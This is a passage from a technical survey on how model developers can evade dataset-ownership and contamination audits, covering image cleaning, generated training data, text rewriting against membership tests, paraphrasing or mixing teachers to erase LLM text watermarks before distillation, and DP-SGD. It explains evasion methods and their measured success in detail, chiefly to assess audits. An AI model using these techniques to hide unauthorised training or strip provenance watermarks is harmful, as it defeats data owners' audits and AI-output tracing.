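Simple alterations appear more dangerous to audits in other experiments. In *DIPBox*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2026) made 20 altered copies of CIFAR-10 using operations such as blurring, added noise, pixelation and JPEG compression. With six of the milder alterations, a model kept 90% to 93% of its original accuracy. Radioactive data and dataset inference each caught one of the 20 copies, the untargeted mark caught four, and data-use auditing caught 15. On FairFace, a collection of face photographs, data-use auditing caught 18 of 20 and the other three caught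 none. These counts cover only altered copies, so some misses may come from audits that were already weak in this set-up. Data-use auditing remained fairly effective in both studies.

### Wavelet filtering and the benchmark's own rule

A wavelet filter splits a picture into a coarse version and layers of increasingly fine detail, shrinks or deletes the weakest detail, and rebuilds the picture. The coarse shapes reach the model, but faint marks disappear along with fine natural texture.

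If Shao and colleagues' own accuracy rule is applied consistently, this filter has no successful evasions, because it lowered accuracy by at least 10.5 points in every test. They credit it with seven, the most for any attack before training.

The filter erased the planted marks. The model trained on filtered images that had carried the clean-label untargeted mark misclassified about 27% of both ordinary and triggered test images, so the trigger had no visible effect. But two of the seven evasions succeeded only narrowly, with a membership score of 0.49 against a cut-off of 0.5 and a domain-watermark rate of 23% against a cut-off of 25%.

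Damaging the images more does not reliably hide their use. Data-use auditing became easier under the same filter. When the owner could see only the model's labels, the audit needed 22% of the pairs, down from 86%.

Shao and colleagues used standard settings for every attack. They note that a developer could often recover accuracy by tuning those settings, though this might make the attack worse at evading audits. A gentler wavelet filter might therefore satisfy the accuracy rule, but the published results do not show that it would still defeat seven audits.

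### Rebuilding images with an autoencoder

In the benchmark, the developer trains the autoencoder for this attack on clean images. It therefore learns to preserve the structure common to natural pictures when it compresses and rebuilds them, but it is not trained to preserve the owner's pattern. The classifier receives images with recognisable shapes and colours, but some fine detail is lost.

This attack was the most effective of the pre-training attacks under the benchmark's rule. It defeated five of nine audits and lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 3.3 points in those tests. The success rate of the target-label mark fell from 100% to 16%, and that of the domain watermark from 67% to 5%. Dataset inference also narrowly failed, with a p-value of 0.08. The results of the two membership tests barely changed, because a rebuilt picture is close enough to the original that the model still responds to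 the original with extra confidence.

The clean-label untargeted mark survived the autoencoder at 72%, while the poison-label version fell to 31%. In the original design by Li and colleagues, the poison-label version uses one fixed pattern, and the clean-label version computes a different alteration for each picture. Some of those alterations may resemble natural image structure closely enough to pass through the autoencoder. The median filter, however, erased the clean-label mark and left the poison-label one intact. An owner who doesn't know how a developer will clean the data therefore can't predict which mark is more likely to survive.

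The autoencoder also left some traces of the mark. An unmarked model gives the target label to about 10% of triggered images, while the model trained on rebuilt images gave it to 16.4%. In a sample of 1,000 triggered images, the probability of getting at least 164 target labels by chance, when about 100 are expected, would be less than one in a billion. The published test still returns a p-value of 1 because of the margin it requires, but an audit without that margin might recover the evidence. Rebuilding the images could itself skew a model's answers, so the owner would need to compare the suspect model with an unmarked model trained on images rebuilt in the same way.

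### Training on generated images

Data synthesis goes further and replaces the pictures with the output of a generator trained on them. The benchmark uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images. The classifier learns the general look of each class without seeing any of the owner's actual pictures. However, it misses whatever the generator reproduces badly, and synthesis takes far more computing time than filtering.

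In tests by Shao and colleagues, this lowered the membership score from 0.62 to 0.47 and defeated data-use auditing completely. Both results make sense because the classifier had no original images to memorise. However, the same membership test gave 0.54 to a dataset that the model had never seen, which the benchmark's cut-off wrongly counts as a detection. A score of 0.47 is therefore convincing evasion, and so is the median filter's 0.55, even though the benchmark counts it as a detection.

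Rapid's score rose to 0.71, although the model had less opportunity to memorise anything. The score also rose under the median and wavelet filters, which lowered accuracy a lot too, and stayed level under the two attacks that lowered accuracy only a little. The score may partly reflect a weaker model and not only membership.

An average score can also hide large differences between examples. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, tested for membership using deliberately mislabelled images, which models memorise strongly. One method they studied condenses CIFAR-10 into a small set of artificial images. When the condensing began from the private pictures, the test identified 18% of the vulnerable members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When it began from unrelated pictures, the test identified only 0.18%, close to chance, but the model's accuracy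 fell from 84% to 75%. With another method, starting from unrelated pictures also left the test near chance but lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. Artificial images can therefore hide membership well, but both the protection and the loss of accuracy depend on how the developer makes them.

The target-label mark survived synthesis almost perfectly, at 99.96%. A generator learns the trigger along with everything else in the training images. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on ten ImageNet classes after adding a trigger to 10% of the pictures and labelling those pictures "garbage truck". Roughly half the training images with that label carried the trigger. When prompted for garbage trucks, the generator put the trigger in 73% of its pictures, and most of those did not show garbage trucks.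 A classifier trained on such images learns the false link between trigger and label that the owner planted.

The link can break when fewer images are marked. At a marking rate of 1%, the generator put the trigger mainly on real garbage trucks. The label was then correct, so the trigger did little to help a classifier predict it. Pan and colleagues found that the trigger's success rate fell from 87% for a classifier trained on the marked originals to under 1% for one trained on generated images. At a marking rate of 5%, it fell only from 99% to 56%. The trigger and the dataset also mattered. A different trigger on another image collection kept a success rate of 48% at a marking rate of 1%. Accuracy fell by 2.5 to 12.5 points across these experiments.

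For the poison-label untargeted mark, the model misclassified 39% of triggered images and about 24% of ordinary ones after synthesis, and 31% and 16% after autoencoder cleaning. The gap is about 15 points in both cases, yet Shao and colleagues report a p-value of 10⁻²⁴³ after synthesis and 1 after cleaning. Their test compares probabilities against a margin instead of counting errors, so similar error rates can lead to opposite conclusions.

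They credit synthesis with four evasions, but the one against the domain watermark lowered accuracy by 12 points, which exceeds their 10% limit on accuracy loss. The other three lowered it by 8 to 10 points. If "10%" means a tenth of the original accuracy instead of ten percentage points, only one of those three qualifies, the evasion of the clean-label untargeted mark. The autoencoder's five evasions meet the limit on either reading.

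Synthesis reduces a model's accuracy less when the generator is better. Models in the benchmark kept 86% to 90% of their original accuracy, while Dong and colleagues' models kept 93% to 97% on CIFAR-10 with newer generators. None of the six earlier audits they tried detected any of their 13 generated versions of the dataset. Those six did not include a target-label backdoor mark, the kind that survived best in the benchmark, so the result does not show that synthesis defeats every audit. The two studies disagree about dataset inference, which detected synthetic training in the benchmark with a p-value of 10⁻³ but failed in Dong and colleagues' tests.

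Dong and colleagues could reliably identify generated copies only by measuring the distance between part of the suspect dataset and the original, which requires access that most owners lack. The margin was thin on CIFAR-10, where generated copies had distances of 1.13 to 1.47, the threshold was 1.49, and the closest independent dataset was at 1.65.

They also argue that a developer cannot move far from the original data without losing accuracy, and they support this with a standard result from learning theory:

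error on the owner's data ≤ error on the altered data + ½ · distance between the two + *λ*

Here *λ* is the lowest combined error any single model could achieve on both. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so it guarantees good performance when the distance and the other two terms are small, but does not prove that performance will be poor when the distance is large. It also has no term for a planted mark, which a developer may be able to erase while moving the data very little.

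### Marks designed to survive cleaning

Owners usually keep their marks small so that nobody notices them. *Domain Watermark*, for example, changes each pixel by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255. A denoiser can easily remove changes that small.

One way to help a mark survive shrinking is to put it in coarser structure. *X-Mark* (Kulkarni, Guo and Huang, 2026) describes a clean-label mark for chest X-rays, which developers routinely shrink before training. A network alters the medically relevant part of each image and is penalised during its training for adding fine detail. The mark's success rate stayed at 100% when the images were reduced to 224 pixels across. It remained effective down to 128 pixels but weakened at 64 and 32. Some older marks did much worse after shrinking, including a warping-based one whose success rate fell to 17%.

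The mark risks false positives. Models that had never trained on the marked X-rays also reacted to it, raising the target label's probability by 0.26 on average. The p-value was 0.41, so the audit did not flag them, but only because it required a rise clearly greater than 0.25. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the mark resembles features that ordinary models learn anyway. That resemblance may help the mark survive cleaning, but it also makes it less distinctive. Their removal tests cover fine-tuning and pruning, not autoencoders or regeneration.

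Surviving everyday image processing is also weak evidence that a mark will survive a developer determined to remove it. In *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied four marks that owners look for in the output of image generators. Two of them, DIAGNOSIS and DiffusionShield, withstood added noise, blurring and JPEG compression. Wang and colleagues then designed a removal method that erased the marks completely without affecting fine-tuning.

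Diffusion purification poses a similar threat. The developer adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which preserves the picture but can erase small planted changes. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks (2025)* tested this on images altered to make models trained on them fail. Purification raised test accuracy from about 10% to over 80% and also made the accompanying watermark harder to detect. The paper sets this weakness aside because the watermark was there to declare the poison, which purification had already neutralised. That reasoning does not help a dataset owner, because the developer still gets useful images with a weaker watermark.

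*FeatMark (2026)*, which places its mark in an image's features, tests more of these threats. The attacker cleans the images before training with one of two purification methods, or tries to remove the mark using autoencoder reconstruction, diffusion regeneration or direct access to the owner's mark detector. These tests concern generators that imitate an owner's pictures, so they do not establish whether a classifier would retain such a mark.

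*DWBench* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 image marks under common conditions, including tests with altered images. No method was best in every setting, and existing marks were unstable when the owner marked only a small share of the dataset. Keeping that share small helps owners hide the marked images, but in the experiments by Pan and colleagues it also made the mark easier to erase by regenerating the images.

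## Rewriting text before training

Cleaning images usually lowers a model's accuracy, but rewriting text lowers it less because the same thing can be said in many ways. A developer can have a language model reword a document until few of its original phrases remain, then train on the new version and keep much of the document's value as training data. This works better against audits that rely more on exact wording, and the standard membership tests rely mostly on it.

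### Why the tests depend on wording

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. Training raises the probability of the tokens that come next in the training text. A model's loss on a text *x* of *n* tokens adds up how poorly it predicted each one:

ℓ(*x*) = −[log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log *p*(*xₙ* | *x*₁, …, *xₙ*₋₁)]

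The simplest test treats a low loss as a sign of membership. As with images, easy examples can cause false positives. *SOFT* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes most later tests as different ways of correcting for this problem.

One correction, Min-K%, ignores the easy words. It averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in the text, for example the bottom fifth. If the model predicts even those fairly well, it has probably met the text before. The ratio test uses a second model for comparison:

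ratio = loss on the suspect model ÷ loss on a reference model

The reference model did not train on the data, so its loss estimates how hard the text is to predict. An unusually low ratio of the suspect model's loss to the reference model's suggests that the suspect model trained on the text. Other tests divide the suspect model's loss by the text's compressed size, or compare it with the model's loss on a lower-case copy.

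All of these tests start from the probability of one particular sequence of tokens. Suppose a clinic's record reads "The patient reported mild dizziness after the second dose", and the developer instead trains on "After dose two, she felt slightly faint". Training raises the probability of "faint" after "slightly". The auditor has only the original record, so they measure the probability of "dizziness" after "mild", which has changed much less. The test score therefore barely moves, even though the model has learned about the side effect.

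Much smaller changes can also make audits less effective. In one experiment by Mangaokar and colleagues, dropping some tokens or changing capitalization cut the loss test's true positive rate from 10.4% to about 4.5%, at a false positive rate of 1%.

A developer may not need to evade these tests if the data went into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A model typically sees each pretraining text only once, and membership tests then perform close to chance. The experiments below therefore concern developers who fine-tune an existing model on the protected text. Zhang and colleagues found that even one pass over the data during fine-tuning left a clear signal.

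### Keeping the meaning and changing the words

Ertan, Böge and colleagues test rewriting as evasion directly in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, which imagines a prosecutor accusing a developer before a judge. Their method, SAGE, has a language model split each document into prose and structure, such as headings, citations and code. It leaves the structure alone and produces several versions of the prose. It then keeps the version with the highest value of

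similarity in meaning − similarity in wording.

To measure how similar the original and rewritten prose are in meaning, they pass both through a separate language model with a sparse autoencoder attached. The autoencoder is a network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features. Only a few features are active at once, and each corresponds roughly to one concept. The score is the cosine similarity between the two sets of features, averaged over the document's passages.

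The wording score averages three measures of overlap between the original text and the new version. The first is the number of words the two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. The other two are the shares of the original's three-word sequences and five-character sequences that reappear in the new version.

The rewritten texts scored between 0.53 and 0.77 for meaning and between 0.19 and 0.38 for wording. Unlike the wording score, the meaning score is hard to interpret, because the same rewrites averaged 0.63 with one measuring model and 0.73 with another. Ertan and colleagues accept that no single value separates preserved meaning from lost meaning. The claim that the developer keeps the benefit of the data therefore rests mostly on how the trained model performs.

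A harsher variant, SAGE-R, also removes the structure and replaces names, numbers and dates with placeholders that the training process ignores.

The texts came from arXiv papers, Wikipedia, PubMed medical papers, Hacker News discussions and general web pages. Ertan and colleagues rewrote them with three language models and fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small open model, on each result for three passes over the data. They then ran nine membership tests, always using the original text, and averaged the scores across the three copies. One test uses only vocabulary, not the model, to check that members and non-members do not simply use different words. The averages below exclude it.

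They also compared two ways of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights. LoRA freezes those weights and trains a small number of additional ones, which takes fewer computing resources and usually leads to less memorisation. The ranges in the table cover the five text sources.

| Fine-tuning and measure | Original text | Rewritten | Rewritten, without facts or structure |
|---|---|---|---|
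| LoRA, average AUC | 0.66–0.69 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.52–0.55 |
| LoRA, ratio test AUC | 0.84–0.92 | 0.67–0.75 | 0.57–0.63 |
| LoRA, ratio test true positives at 1% false positives | 12–20% | 3–8% | 1–6% |
| Full, average AUC | 0.96–0.97 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.63–0.73 |
| Full, ratio test AUC | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 |
| Full, ratio test true positives at 1% false positives | 100% | 75–97% | 18–60% |

When a developer fine-tunes a model with LoRA, rewriting the text first makes it very hard to prove that they used a particular document. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best test identifies at most 8% of the documents after rewriting, compared with at most 20% before.

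With full fine-tuning, rewriting alone does not evade the audit, since the ratio test still identifies at least three-quarters of the documents. Ertan and colleagues put the remaining AUC at 0.7 to 0.8, which is lower than most of their averages for rewritten text and far lower than the ratio test's results. They argue that a statistical signal is not necessarily usable evidence, because rewriting shifts the scores and makes any fixed threshold unreliable. This is a problem for auditors who have no comparable texts from which to set a threshold. Auditors who have such texts can set it at a 1% false positive rate, and the ratio test still works at that threshold.

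Some of the surviving evidence probably comes from details that rewriting leaves in place, such as names, figures, technical terms and citations. Removing these details as well as rewording the text lowered every score. Removing them without rewording the text hardly helped the developer, since the average AUC under full fine-tuning stayed at 0.91 to 0.95. Either the wording or the facts alone leave enough evidence for a test.

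Ertan and colleagues judge documents one at a time, but the owner of a whole dataset can pool them, as in dataset inference. Suppose the owner applies a test with an AUC of only 0.56 to 1,000 texts from the dataset and 1,000 comparable texts that the developer could not have used. A rank-sum test, which checks whether one group tends to score higher than the other, would produce a result that strong by chance about twice in a million tries. The comparison texts would have to be very well matched. Individual tests already had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.52 on these collections before any fine-tuning, so the owner should also run the test on the untuned model and look for a change.

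### What the rewritten data still teaches

Ertan and colleagues tested the LoRA models' utility with 325 questions about each text source, and three language models graded the answers out of 100. The untuned model averaged 47.8, the model trained on the original text 49.5, and the models trained on rewritten text 52.8. They suggest that varied wording makes the model less likely to fit the surface form of the text, so it learns the content better.

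The result only weakly supports the claim that rewriting need not reduce a model's performance. Training on the original text raised the score by less than two points, so the questions barely measure what a model can learn from the data. The harsher variant averaged 49.1, which Ertan and colleagues describe as no loss of utility. However, the model trained on rewritten web pages scored about the same as before fine-tuning (45.2 against 45.1), and the one trained on rewritten Hacker News text scored worse (39.3 against 42.1). In those cases, rewriting hid the data, but the developer gained nothing from training on it. Removing facts would be especially counterproductive for a developer who wants a model to know dosages or case law.

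### Rewriting only the riskiest examples

Zhang and colleagues designed SOFT to protect the privacy of people whose data appears in a fine-tuning set, but a developer could use it to evade an audit. The model first trains on the whole dataset once. On each later pass, SOFT finds the examples on which the model's loss is lower than its average loss on unseen text, because a membership test is most likely to detect these. SOFT replaces them with partly reworded versions and leaves the rest unchanged.

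Rewriting only selected examples protects the quality of the data. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote every example, the tests caught almost nothing, but the model's predictions got worse. On arXiv papers, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 12.26 to 9.78. Fine-tuning with SOFT's selective rewriting lowered it to 10.49, about 70% of that improvement, and added about 16% to the computing time.

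Zhang and colleagues report that, across six text sources, SOFT reduced the average AUC from 0.819 to 0.540 and the true positive rate at 1% false positives from 36% to 2.9%. SOFT looks much better than SAGE, although it changes less of the text.

Ertan and colleagues could not reproduce this result. They found that SOFT's published code adds LoRA weights to the model and trains all the weights, old and new, but saves only the added ones. The testing script then loads the original model without them, so the tests run on a model that was never trained on the protected data and find nothing. Ertan and colleagues got SOFT's low scores this way, but they could not get its high scores for ordinary fine-tuning, and they do not know how Zhang and colleagues obtained those. After they corrected the code, SOFT still weakened the tests but left more evidence than SAGE did. Under full fine-tuning, that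 puts its score well above the reported 0.540.

The headline figures in *SOFT* are not safe to rely on, though the fault may not affect every result. The perplexity of 10.49, for instance, differs from the untuned model's, so that measurement must have used a model that had learned something.

A later result appears to support them. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a test that looks for short stretches of unusually well-predicted text instead of averaging over the whole document. SOFT reduced this test's AUC from 0.837 to about 0.494. The test would give the same result on a model that had never seen the data, so the same fault could explain the drop if the experiment used the published code. The idea behind the test is still useful to auditors, because if memorisation shows up in short bursts, they may be able to detect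 training on a rewrite that leaves a few distinctive phrases intact.

### Querying with many paraphrases

An auditor who suspects rewriting can produce many paraphrases of the protected text, run a membership test on each, and combine the scores. Some of the paraphrases may be closer than the original to the version the developer trained on.

Ertan and colleagues leave this for future work. Zhang and colleagues did try it, on arXiv papers only. They assumed that the auditor knew which model had done the rewriting and used the same one to generate several variants of each text. They combined several tests into one score, with these results:

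| What the auditor did | AUC | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Tested a model trained without SOFT | 0.807 | 25.8% |
| Queried with the original text | 0.568 | 3.3% |
| Pooled scores over several paraphrases | 0.595 | 14.9% |
| Tested only the examples SOFT had left alone | 0.651 | 8.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that SOFT's performance "remains unaffected". The AUC supports this, but pooling more than quadrupled the share of documents the auditor could identify with confidence, and recovered over half of what the auditor could have identified without SOFT. Given the problems with the code, this result justifies little more than repeating the experiment. The experiment also gave the auditor an advantage that a real one might lack, because a developer would not reveal which model did the rewriting.

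*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) describes a test that compares the probability a model assigns to the original text with the average probability it assigns to several slightly altered versions. The test works if the model assigns a higher probability to the exact original, so a developer who trained on one of the altered versions would make the test less reliable.

Paraphrases are easy to make. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), reworded medical questions and answers stayed close in meaning to the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.95 that was almost the same for members and non-members. Matching the developer's paraphrase is harder, because a document of any length has an enormous number of possible paraphrases and the auditor's must overlap with the one the developer used. The auditor also needs to paraphrase texts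 that the developer certainly did not use, in the same way, to learn what scores to expect from a model that was not trained on the audited text.

### Traces of watermarked output

So far the owner has released ordinary text and looked for signs of memorisation. The owner can also mark the text, and companies that run language models can do this automatically because they control how their models choose words. They worry that a developer will distil their model, the teacher, into a rival student model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use forbid customers to train competing models this way.

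The basic scheme divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. At each step, the model computes the division from a secret key and the last few tokens, then slightly raises the probability of the green tokens. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If a share *γ* of the vocabulary is green, and a text of *T* tokens contains *G* green ones, the test statistic is

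*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*γ*(1 − *γ*)*T*).

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and uses in its Gemini chatbot, draws several candidate tokens and picks one through a series of knockout rounds. Random scores that depend on a key decide each round. To detect the watermark, the key holder checks whether the text's tokens score higher than expected by chance.

A student model that trains on watermarked text picks up some of the teacher's bias. Sander and colleagues called this effect radioactivity in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), taking the name from the earlier image mark. They found that without a watermark, it is hard to tell in realistic conditions whether a student trained on a given model's output. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that with a watermark, they could detect such training with a p-value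 below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the student's fine-tuning text was watermarked.

The auditor can detect even a very slight bias in the student because they can ask for as much text as they like. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the student chooses green tokens 52% of the time. In 1,000 tokens of output, *z* is about 1.3, which could easily be chance. In 100,000 tokens, it is about 12.6, which is too high to plausibly be chance.

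### Paraphrasing watermarked text

*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a developer can remove the watermark's trace by rewriting the teacher's answers before training. The teacher, GLM-4-9b-chat, produced 200,000 watermarked question-and-answer pairs, and the student was Llama-7b. The researchers tried ordinary paraphrasing with a standard tool and targeted paraphrasing, which estimates the watermark's rule and then steers the new wording away from it.

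The window in the table below is the number of tokens the rule covers, including the one it affects. The favoured tokens are always the same with a window of one, but depend on the previous two tokens with a window of three. The last three columns give the median p-value for the student's output.

| Watermark | Window | Output examined (tokens) | No rewriting | Ordinary paraphrase | Targeted paraphrase |
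|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 1 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸¹ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 |
| Green list | 2 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁷⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.74 |
| Green list | 3 | 1 million | 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| SynthID-Text | 1 | 3,000 | 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| SynthID-Text | 2 | 30,000 | 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 | 0.45 |
| SynthID-Text | 3 | 1 million | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Ordinary paraphrasing removed the great majority of the trace, but the audit still detected the rest when the green-list window was short. A paraphrase keeps some of the teacher's word choices, which still favour green-list words. The evidence also grew stronger as the auditor collected more output. With a window of one, the p-value fell from 0.007 at 1,000 tokens to 10⁻⁵ at 3,000. Targeted paraphrasing eliminated the trace in every case.

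The last row is perhaps the most important for owners. SynthID-Text with a window of three left no detectable trace in the student, even though the developer had rewritten nothing. The green list with a window of four also left none. Students easily learn simple rules about common words, but a rule that depends on several preceding tokens has too many cases, most of which rarely appear in the student's training data. A watermark can therefore identify a model's text well but fail to identify a student trained on that text.

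Paraphrasing made distillation less effective and took much longer than training the student. On MT-Bench, which grades a model's written answers out of ten, the student scored 2.64 before distillation and between 3.86 and 4.24 after it. With ordinary paraphrasing it scored 2.90 to 3.40, keeping 16% to 56% of the gain. With targeted paraphrasing it kept at most 27%, and in one case it scored lower than before distillation. Ordinary paraphrasing took about 32 hours on eight high-end processors and targeted paraphrasing took 37, while training the student took about one hour.

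These results differ sharply from those of Ertan and colleagues, in whose experiments rewriting did not reduce performance. The rewriting tools partly explain the difference. Pan, Liu and colleagues used Dipper, a 2023 paraphraser that was weaker than the teacher and made the teacher's answers worse, while Ertan and colleagues used recent commercial models to prepare data for a small one. A developer with a better rewriter should lose less performance. But if the rewriter is as good as the teacher, the developer has less reason to copy the teacher.

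Mixing text from several sources takes less work than rewriting it. Pan, Liu and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two watermarked teachers, one using a green list and the other SynthID-Text. The p-values rose from 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁸ for the green list and from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003 for SynthID-Text. As they added teachers with different green lists, detection became steadily harder, while the student performed just as well. A developer might mix sources just to get more varied data, so a teacher's owner could lose the watermark evidence without anyone trying to evade the audit.

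The trace can also fade after distillation. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that student models can learn to produce strongly watermarked text, but that further training on normal text removes this behavior.

Newer marks are designed specifically to detect distillation. In *TextSeal* (2026), the owner feeds the teacher's reasoning texts into the student and checks whether the student's top predictions favour the marked tokens. This can detect biases too weak to show in the student's writing, but it depends on the student having trained on similar texts, so paraphrasing should weaken it too. The mark does not make the data less useful. A student trained on marked solutions scored 81.0% on a set of school mathematics problems, against 78.8% for one trained on unmarked solutions.

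*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a way to mark a student model that never sees the teacher's text. The developer uses the teacher only to score the student's answers, then trains the student to earn higher scores. The teacher's owner biases the scores according to a secret code, and the student gradually adopts a recognisable form of answer and way of solving problems. The developer cannot evade the mark by paraphrasing because there is no teacher text to paraphrase. The mark remained detectable after further training, though a targeted removal attempt weakened it more.

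### A watermark already in use

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the method is a version of SynthID-Text, which the company adopted to comply with European Union rules on labelling AI-generated content. It is a useful case for judging how much such a watermark could help a distillation audit.

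The watermark uses a secret key and "a few words that come before" to make each low-stakes word choice. If "a few" means three or more, the experiments by Pan, Liu and colleagues suggest that a student model would learn little or none of the watermark. The experiments used small models and one teacher, so a larger student trained on far more text might learn more of it.

The watermark is also weakest where text has only one correct continuation, and Anthropic gives code and arithmetic as examples. If a student model were trained mainly on such text, its training data would contain few watermarked choices. Anthropic had not yet added the watermark to models launched before 2 August 2026, so text that developers had already collected from those models would not carry it.

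Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. However, Claude's own translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word, and its paraphrases should carry it for the same reason. A developer who used Claude to disguise another company's output could end up with a student model that carries Claude's watermark instead.

In *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, Stellman (November 2026) reported that most people still had no way to test for Claude's watermark, since AI companies keep their detectors and keys private. If a company used its own watermark to accuse a rival of distillation, others would have to take its word for the result or persuade it to share the key.

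### Benchmark questions

Publishers of benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, also have reason to audit, because a developer who trains on the test questions gets a higher score without a better model. Researchers call such training contamination. Rewording the questions first may not reduce the gain in score, because the answers stay the same.

Some contamination tests can be evaded with even less effort. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* describes a test by Oren and colleagues that relies on the order of the questions. A model trained on the published file should assign the questions a higher probability in their original order than in a random one. A developer can defeat the test by shuffling the file before training, without changing the wording of any question.

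In another method, STAMP, the publisher writes several versions of each question, releases one and keeps the others secret. The publisher then checks whether the released versions are more predictable to the suspect model than the secret ones. Rewording the released questions could weaken this test, much as blurring can weaken a similar method for images, data-use auditing.

These tests are unreliable even when the developer does nothing to evade them. In the same work, researchers fine-tuned four models on 1,000 marked questions from each of three benchmarks. STAMP's median p-value was below 0.05 in only 7 of the 12 combinations. A green-list watermark succeeded in 10 of the 12 when the auditor could see the model's next-token predictions. When the auditor could see only the model's output text, the same watermark succeeded in 10 of 60 runs, and one based on SynthID-Text succeeded in 36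 of 60. The researchers' own mark, which makes chosen pairs of words appear together more often, succeeded in 58 of 60. It weakened only slightly when they deleted words at random, swapped in synonyms or added emoji. A thorough rewrite is a harder test because it can separate the paired words throughout the dataset.

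## Adding noise and limiting memorisation during training

A developer can also leave the data unchanged and alter the training so that the model retains less about individual examples. This weakens internal-feature audits because they depend on overfitting, a model's closer fit to its training examples than to new examples of the same kind. Zhu and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier whose loss on test images was over a thousand times its loss on training images. Such a model can still be accurate, because training keeps raising its confidence on images it already labels correctly. A developer who closed the gap between training and test loss without losing accuracy would weaken every internal-feature audit.

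### Regularisation

The most common form of regularisation adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

error on the training data + *λ* · (sum of the squared weights)

A larger *λ* makes it harder for the network to fit the quirks of single examples. Label smoothing, another form of regularisation, trains the model towards, say, 90% confidence in the correct label instead of 100%.

Neither helped the developer much. When Zhu and colleagues tried each against four audits, all four still detected the data. The weight penalty raised the p-value of dataset inference from 0.002 to 0.007, still below their threshold of 0.01. It also seemed to strengthen some planted marks. The success rate of Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor mark, rose from 87% to 96%. The rise may be partly chance, but there is little reason to expect a penalty on learning the quirks of individual images to suppress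 a pattern that appears in a tenth of them.

Mixup did better. It trains the model on blends of two images with blended labels, such as 70% cat and 30% dog, so few of the training images are unblended originals. Dataset inference failed, with a p-value of 0.09, while accuracy stayed within a point of ordinary training. Narcissus still succeeded 72% of the time. Zhu and colleagues report results for mixup against only three audits, but the failure is a problem for dataset inference because many developers use mixup simply to get a better model.

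Training fewer weights has a similar effect in language models. In the rewriting experiments by Ertan, Böge and colleagues, LoRA left far less evidence for membership tests than full fine-tuning did, even when the developer did not rewrite the text. The LoRA models also gained little knowledge from the text, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from avoiding memorisation that the developer did not need.

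### How DP-SGD works

Regularisation discourages memorisation, whereas differential privacy puts a provable limit on it. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call a training procedure *M* (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *d* and *d*′ that differ in one example, and any set *S* of possible trained models,

Pr[*M*(*d*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*d*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*.

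Under differential privacy, adding or removing one training example can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited factor. A smaller *ε*, known as the privacy budget, means a stricter limit. *δ* allows a small probability of exceeding that limit, preferably less than one divided by the number of training examples.

DP-SGD achieves this by changing how the model learns from each batch of examples. In ordinary training, the computer works out a gradient for the batch, which is the change in the weights that would most quickly reduce the error, and moves the weights a little that way. DP-SGD computes a separate gradient *g* for every example and clips it to a maximum length *C*:

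clipped *g* = *g* · min(1, *C* / length of *g*)

DP-SGD scales any gradient longer than the limit *C* down to length *C* and leaves shorter ones unchanged. Odd examples, such as mislabelled pictures, tend to have long gradients, so they lose the most influence. DP-SGD then adds up the clipped gradients, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σC* in every direction, and divides by the batch size. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that clipping stops any one record from dominating the update, and the noise masks what remains of its contribution.

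Each training step uses up some of the privacy budget, so the developer has to add up the total. Abadi and colleagues introduced a more precise way to do this. For a run of 10,000 steps, each using 1% of the data, their method gave an *ε* of 1.26, while the best earlier method gave 9.34 for the same model. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example, a model with an *ε* of 10 under a modern analysis and 8,421 under a naive one. Because *ε* is a proven upper limit on how much the model leaks, not a measurement of it, values from two studies are comparable only if the studies used comparable accounting methods.

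DP-SGD is also slow. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) identifies computing a separate gradient for each training example as the slowest part, and the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) adds that these gradients take much more memory. In the benchmark by Shao and colleagues, the training-time attacks, including DP-SGD, took roughly 1.5 to 13.6 times as long as ordinary training.

### The limit on membership tests

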